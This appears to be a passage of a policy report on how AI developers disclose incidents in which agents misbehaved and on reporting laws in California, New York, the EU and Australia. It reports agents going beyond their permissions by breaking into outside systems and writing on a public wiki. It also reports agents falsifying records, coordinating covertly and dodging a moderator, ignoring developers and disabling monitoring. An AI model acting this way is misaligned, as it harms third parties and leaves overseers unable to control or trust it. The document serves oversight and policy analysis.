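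Sampling could not solve every problem. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, mostly in small and obvious tests, and the reviewers could not rule out subtler falsification. They also had far too much material to read, so they analysed it with copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

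### DseWiki

While OpenAI was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, evidence of another incident was publicly visible on DseWiki, an old German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. In May and June, OpenAI's agents used it to exchange answers during a timed research test, although they had permission only to read the web, not to write on it.

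*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline. The agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

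Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published these findings on 4 September. After the Hugging Face attack, they had searched the internet for traces of AI agents. The moderator had seen the edits three months earlier, but had no obvious way to know that a swarm of AI agents had made them or whom to tell.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. According to Fortune, the researchers saw that visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses had come to the wiki shortly before the activity stopped. They inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. The timing is suggestive, but the test could also have ended by itself, and the burst in July shows that any shutdown was incomplete. Reuters, as Willison quotes it, cited two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before 4 September and kept it quiet while they dealt with the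 Hugging Face attack. Four people told Reuters that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

On either account, OpenAI knew before the public did. The disclosure gap could have lasted as long as 74 days, from 22 June to 4 September, or only a few weeks. Willison found a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was on public, searchable websites. Perhaps nobody planned one. A company busy with a serious break-in may treat thousands of odd edits on a forgotten wiki as minor, and no rule clearly required it to do otherwise.

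OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. An agent-filled wiki fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. On 7 September a European Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not give the date, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the wiki voluntarily or only after the researchers had published.

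After confirming its role, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Abdullahi points out in *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* that until such standards exist, companies have considerable room to decide which behaviour to disclose.

### Why the published counts differ

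News reports gave several figures for the activity on DseWiki, all based on evidence that outsiders had collected:

| What the figure counts | Figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | About 18,000 | ICT Business |
| Edits identified as the agents' | Nearly 17,000 | ICT Business |
| Edits | More than 15,000 | Reuters, as reported by tbreak |
| Edits on 4,584 pages | 14,666 | EFE |
| Agents | 3,103 | EFE |
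| Names that agents gave themselves | 3,700 | *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* |

The counts differ partly because they use different units. A post is a message, while an edit is a saved change to a page, so their totals need not match. The number of names can also differ from the number of agents, because one agent can use several names and two agents can choose the same one. That may be why *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 names and EFE reports only 3,103 agents.

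The total also depends on how a researcher separates the agents' edits from those of the moderator, ordinary users and spammers, and a stricter test gives a lower number. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that 98.5% of the identified edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many others, so an Azure address alone is weak evidence that OpenAI's agents made an edit. The choice of start date can also change the total, which may or may not include failed attempts. According to tbreak (2026), the agents first tried to write on a group of German wikis on 11 May but did not succeed until 24 May.

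All these counts are for one website. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that, within hours of the publication, volunteers were finding other places where agents had gathered. Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional websites by 9 September. Byrd told the magazine that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period covered in the original report.

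Satter and Seetharaman, two Reuters journalists, reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Many had searched for text or usernames identical to those on DseWiki, or for answers to the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. This method works well for finding sites where the same agents repeated themselves, but it would miss agents working on a different task under different names. The outside investigators' list therefore probably leaned towards activity like what they had already seen.

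### Incidents at outside testers, and at Anthropic and Meta

Independent testers also had incidents that summer, two of which involved OpenAI's models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, began a hacking test on simulated networks on 25 July and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI published its account the next day. AISI acknowledged that it had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which may have contributed to the events.

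The other tester was Irregular, a security company, which notified OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. A target in the exercise had a made-up name that happened to belong to a real website, and a model attacked that website, apparently treating it as part of the simulation. OpenAI also disclosed this incident on 4 August. Irregular had also found related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment.

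Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left them in an environment without a sandbox. The campaign considers OpenAI's case the most serious. A company that believes its model is in a closed test has little reason to look for victims, so a detection gap is likely.

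In the two Anthropic cases from the first section, the false police tip and the incomplete visa applications, the receiving agency was best placed to notice the false information early, if it had known what to look for.

### OpenAI's search of its old records

OpenAI steadily learned more about its agents' behaviour after July. On 28 July it said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's accounts. It also said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and it has maintained that since.

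On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the oldest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In some, models had uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In another, a model had searched for other people's access keys and then invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures. OpenAI found 27 cases in which an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers.

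On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties, including governments, universities and public agencies. It explained that research tasks often send models to official websites. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, two newspapers named the SEC and the federal education and commerce departments among those affected.

A week later the reported figure was more than 100 organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that this figure covered notifications sent by 26 September, one day after the announcement about dozens of organisations, so most of the apparent increase is probably a matter of wording.

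The number of organisations notified is also not a count of incidents, because one organisation may have had many. OpenAI sends a notice when a model may have bypassed security controls or made a service less available, or when the model's misbehaviour harmed a third party's website, so failed attempts may not count. OpenAI generally withholds the organisations' names to protect them, so outsiders cannot easily check the list.

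Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expects the search to take months. To judge whether 100 organisations is most of the total or a small part of it, a regulator would need to know how much of this data OpenAI had searched by 26 September and how many cases its search tends to miss.

OpenAI said it started late because it had first regarded the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. This matters for reporting because a security team looks for the point of entry and closes it, while a team that suspects a general tendency in the models has to search everything those models have done. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team,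 told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient controls and that its models' abilities had grown faster than it expected.

### How long each delay lasted

The table counts days from the first known act in each incident. "Notice" means telling the affected organisation, except in the AISI and Irregular cases, where it means telling OpenAI.

| Incident and start | Days to detection | Days to notice | Days to publication | Main gap |
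|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training, 26 May | About 0, by one team | Unclear | Up to 92 | Disclosure, starting inside the company |
| Agents take over OpenAI's Artifactory, 26 June | 1 for an alert; 9 for the takeover | 10 (to JFrog) | Up to 61 | Detection, then disclosure |
| Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 for an alert; 9 for the link | 9 | 5 by Hugging Face; 10 by OpenAI | Detection |
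| DseWiki, 24 May | 29, if the researchers' inference is right | Unclear | 103, by outside researchers | Definition and disclosure |
| AISI's test, 25 July | Up to 3 | Up to 9 | Up to 10 | Brief detection and disclosure gaps |
| Irregular's test, date unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 6 after OpenAI was told | Detection |
| Oldest of OpenAI's six incidents, October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | About 11 months | Definition, perhaps detection |
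| Anthropic's false police tip, July | 7 weeks to 3 months | Unclear | At least 7 weeks | Detection |

The public heard soonest when someone other than the developer was watching the systems and had a reason to speak. Hugging Face published five days after the break-in began, and AISI detected its incident through monitoring within three days. Delays were longest when the developer held nearly all the evidence, or when the evidence was public but nobody knew it mattered. With so few cases, this is only a tendency, and the table omits any incidents nobody has found.

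The Hugging Face row also shows why the single figure of ten days is misleading. OpenAI published a day after making the link. Almost all the delay came earlier, when it either did not know or had not connected what different employees knew, so a stricter publication deadline would have saved a day at most.

### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing future cases of misbehaviour by its models. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The third track is slower and will generally apply to complex cases that involve third parties. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it has finished investigating. Employees who think the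 company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if overruled.

Chen said OpenAI had taken this step voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. The appeal is useful because the events of May and June showed that some employees may understand a problem before their managers do. But OpenAI chooses the track, and legal or security obligations can further delay the details.

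DseWiki shows why that choice matters. If OpenAI did learn of the agents on 22 June, a 12-business-day deadline would have expired around 9 July, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face and others would have had at least some warning that OpenAI's agents were getting around their restrictions and working together. But because the wiki belonged to someone else, OpenAI could have put the case on the slower track and published much later.

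## Duties and powers that now reach AI developers

A few laws now go further than OpenAI's voluntary deadlines. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already require developers to report certain incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no federal equivalent. Legislators wrote all three laws before the summer of 2026 and, judging by the definitions, mostly had deaths, stolen models and very large losses in mind. Agents that break into other organisations' computers without hurting anyone do not fit those definitions well.

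### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, have additional duties. The law also applies to models that a developer uses only internally.

Developers must report critical safety incidents. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

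- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

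A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

An intrusion that injures nobody will usually fall outside the first three categories. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and wipes $900 million worth of company records. If nobody is hurt and the agent has not deceived its developer, SB 53 requires no report.

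The Hugging Face attack comes closest to the fourth category. The outside reviewers found that agents had falsified some records and wanted their cheating to look legitimate. ExploitGym was a test of hacking, so OpenAI could not easily argue that it was designed to elicit deception. But the category also requires that the deception served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring and demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer could honestly conclude that it had not. A later discovery seems to fit better. According to a lawsuit described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The posts on DseWiki probably fall outside all four categories.

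A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline has limited value as a warning because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Outside the deception category, harm must have occurred before the developer has to warn anyone of further danger.

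The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. It does not have to name the affected organisations or say how many there were. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, so one in Optus's position could leave its first figure uncorrected without breaking this provision. A separate clause prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith.

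The law firm Goodwin explains that California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to report or makes a prohibited statement. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but the reporting provisions give it no power to ask follow-up questions.

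Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI reported any of its incidents in California, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The Office's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymised.

SB 53 lets the Office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rules if the federal standards are at least equivalent, a power that could matter more if federal policy changes. A developer can then choose to follow the federal version, and if it does, breaking that version violates SB 53. Federal guidance that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore bind a developer in California that opts in.

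### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She thought the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

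The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and requires the same four items in an incident report. An intrusion that injures no one is therefore likely to raise the same difficulty in New York as in California.

New York's deadline is much shorter. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. They will report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that closed Signature Bank. The office can also write rules, whereas California's law lets its counterpart do so only to recognise federal standards. The New York office might use this power to require supplementary reports or a count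 of affected organisations, although a developer could challenge rules that went beyond the statute.

The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* also lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file required disclosures, a seventh of what GM paid per day in 2014. The attorney general enforces the act, and individuals cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

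### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has a broader list of harms. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

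A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that has not signed must still report without undue delay under the Act, but has no fixed deadline.

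Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Danger alone does not place an agent that escapes from a hacking test in this category.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July. The Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, so the first notice met the five-day deadline. Officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported.

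OpenAI's other incidents were harder to classify. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. If that account is right, OpenAI may have had nothing to report. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be.

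Euractiv also lists the wiki among the unreported incidents, although the Commission had confirmed a filing in early September. Nobody has said which obligation OpenAI filed the report under, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must describe precisely what the company plans to do.

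### Does the AI Act cover tests before release?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its developer puts it on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. If the exemption applies, the Act did not require OpenAI to give the prompt notice it gave.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that other lawyers agree. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened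 with Hugging Face.

The exemption for testing plainly covers running ExploitGym, but it less clearly covers breaking into another company, which was no part of the test. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions". It would be hard for the Commission to apply that exclusion to an accidental escape, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory.

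Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One possible difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was already on the market. A developer that tests only unreleased models would have a stronger claim to the exemption.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then be enforcing the duty to assess and reduce risks, so it would not have to show that a particular test result was reportable. It would still have to persuade a court that this duty covers internal research.

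The dispute matters because developers often test their most capable models for months before releasing them, and may never release some. California's law clearly covers unreleased models, but it generally requires a report only when there is injury, enormous damage or deception. The European law covers more kinds of harm but may not apply to unreleased models. If an unreleased agent broke into a company's systems and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it under either law.

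### What Brussels asked, and when

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can send a provider a request for information (RFI) to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of possible fines. If the answer is inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request, answering it incompletely or misleadingly, or obstructing an evaluation.

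The Commission probably sent the first requests a few days before 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29–30 August.

In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. On 1 September Regnier told reporters that the Commission was in close contact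 with OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. He gave no details.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In Dublin the same day, Virkkunen again said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

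These topics concern a company's general practices, so a developer could answer every question about its sandboxes and monitors without saying how often agents had got past them. Virkkunen said in Lisbon the following month that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers.

On Friday 6 November, the Commission directly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which of them had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports what Virkkunen told four journalists about the request in Lisbon a few days later. She said officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall view. She added that they had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Bloomberg's sources date the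 questions about the incidents to October, so the Commission may have sent an earlier version.

Virkkunen was describing gaps in both detection and disclosure. By 6 November, 108 days had passed since OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and 96 since the Commission gained its powers. Asking in August would have given officials a dated first figure, though not a full count, because OpenAI was still searching its records. Later answers could have shown how fast the total was growing.

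Limited staff may be part of the explanation. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office were working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

How much force the October letters carried is also uncertain. Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission can send either a simple request or a formal decision, and that it has not disclosed which it used. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request receives another before it risks a fine. In an emergency, the Commission would therefore have to wait for at least one extra deadline to pass.

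On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet found a violation or fined anyone. Both companies have answered without waiting for a court to interpret the research exemption, but either could still use it to contest a fine.

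### Demands in the United States

Without a federal reporting duty to enforce, American officials used older powers.

On 30 September Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI. He was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the subpoena extended to other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta said developers were responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information.

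Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after announcing the subpoena. He alleges that OpenAI's inadequate safeguards are a public nuisance and that its claims about safety are deceptive. Neither allegation requires a critical safety incident as SB 53 defines it, so Bonta does not have to prove that anyone was injured. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also accuses the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

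Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of "80 known incidents". That figure counts incidents, so it can't be compared with the more than 100 organisations OpenAI had notified. In the complaint, he wrote that the true extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because the company had not been transparent. The state therefore sued without a reliable total, even though it had subpoena power. The lawsuit gives it more ways to obtain documents and testimony, but the court will set the timetable.

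The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. They seek documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as part of an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency also planned to question third parties later, which could help it check the companies' answers. But the FTC's authority here depends on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it might not cover an agent that misbehaves in a test without harming consumers or contradicting its developer's promises.

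The White House made the broadest demand but cited the least legal authority for it. On 4 October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After reports that an Anthropic model had filed false visa applications and given police a tip about a fictitious killing, the task force said that notifying those affected and repairing the damage was "not optional". It called this a critical national security obligation and demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic. The task force said it would not tolerate late reports, but RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* points out that its statement specified no penalty.

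A statement like this cannot create a legal duty by itself. On 17 October Clayton said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. The accord that the largest developers signed at the White House in late September is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

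Companies still have reasons to comply. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps lead the task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A developer that ignored the White House could expect questions from the FTC, which can compel answers.

### Proposals for new duties

Australia has gone furthest towards a new reporting law in response to an incident. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data entered three government websites and opened private files containing general Medicare data but no personal information. OpenAI did not detect this until August and told the government in September, through a low-level public inbox. The agency responsible took four days to investigate and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity. The agent had broken no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia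 to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to require companies to report breaches and other harms caused by AI by a deadline it has not yet set, and to have a regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties. Companies that report in time should receive some protection from penalties (a safe harbour). National standards due by the end of 2026 are meant to specify how developers must notify the government, so that another warning does not go to a general inbox.

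Officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by AI models. This could make companies less willing to comply with the reporting duty if their reports can be used to prosecute them, even with a safe harbour from civil fines.

In the US Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would create a federal reporting duty. Three broader proposals would change what the government can learn from developers. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026, explains that each of the three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. These proposals would not override stronger state laws.

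Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could withhold approval until the developer answered its questions. This may be more persuasive than a fine, but it would give the regulator less leverage over a model that the developer never intended to release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who still missed the damage at Davis-Besse. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would depend more on evaluations and on what companies disclosed.

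In January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department began requiring some AI developers to share safety test results and other "vital information" about models that posed risks to national security, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some control over industry. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, and the department would not say which companies had to report. The requirement came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A president can therefore impose a reporting duty without waiting for Congress, and the next president can remove it the same way.

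### The duties and demands compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. It leaves out the bills in Congress.

| Duty or demand | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Follow-up power | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | None for the Office in the reporting provisions; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
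| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The office can write rules; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office | Requests for information, then evaluation of the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
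| AI Act, Article 91 (EU) | The Commission's request | Set in the request | AI Office | Evaluation of the model; corrective measures | Same as for Article 55 |
| California's subpoena to OpenAI | The attorney general's investigation | Set in the subpoena | Attorney general | Court enforcement | Up to the court |
| FTC civil investigative demands | Possible violations of consumer protection law | Set in the demand | FTC | Court enforcement; demands to third parties | None unless a company defies a court order |
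| White House statement | AI incidents that affect others | Immediately | Affected organisations and the authorities | None stated | None stated |
| Australia's planned duty | Breaches and other harms caused by AI | Not yet set | Not yet settled | Evaluations by a new regulator | Not yet set; criminal penalties under consideration |

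## What an order to an AI developer should ask for

A regulator that can send a special order can describe in it the events it wants to know about, without waiting for legislators to close the definition gap in today's AI laws. It then has to decide which models to cover, when the deadlines start, and which figures would show how much information is missing. It can borrow from several published designs for AI incident reports, though most were written for standing reporting duties.

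### Which events to ask about

The narrowest choice is to ask only about serious harm that has already happened. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later. They warn that broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried important reports among trivial ones. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, also wants a focus on critical incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*.

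In *AI Incidents*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2025) would make near misses reportable too. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. A near miss resembles an accident in everything except the outcome, and it may show what prevented the harm. They would keep reporting voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event.

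The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, recommends voluntary channels for most near misses in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), arguing that a broad duty to report could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Since March 2025, the Forum's members have had an agreement to share some safety information with one another. The agreement may help them, but it doesn't give a regulator or a hacked company any right to the information.

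As a rough test of these definitions, the table shows the earliest known event that would have met each one in OpenAI's Hugging Face and DseWiki cases from 2026.

| Events the order covers | First event that qualifies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Agents enter a Modal customer's application, if a break-in counts as harm | 9 July |
| Unauthorised access to outside systems | Agents with permission only to read the web write on DseWiki | 24 May |
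| Evasion of controls | Agents that should have worked separately leave one another notes | 12 May |
| Near misses | Agents try to write on German wikis and fail | 11 May |

OpenAI could have reported only what its staff noticed, and a team noticed the notes and the internet access around 26 May. An order covering outside access or evasion could therefore have produced a warning about six weeks before the first break-in. Covering near misses as well would have added at most one day of warning. One developer's experience over one summer isn't conclusive, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from covering access and evasion.

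Unauthorized access is also easy to establish, because a log shows whether an agent connected to a system it had no permission to use, and nobody has to predict how bad the consequences might have been. Evasion needs a tighter definition, since models often take shortcuts. An order could limit it to disabling, deceiving or bypassing a control that restricts or monitors the agent. For near misses, the regulator could ask for a count of each type and request details only where a count looks odd. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies regulatory credit for disclosing near misses, which might lead them to report more honestly.

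The order must also define what counts as one case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The agents on DseWiki made about 13,000 edits in a week, which could mean one report or 13,000. A regulator can avoid both extremes by asking for one report on each group of events with a common cause. Each report would also give the number of agent runs (a run is one agent's work on one task) and the number of organisations affected.

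### Which models and tests to cover

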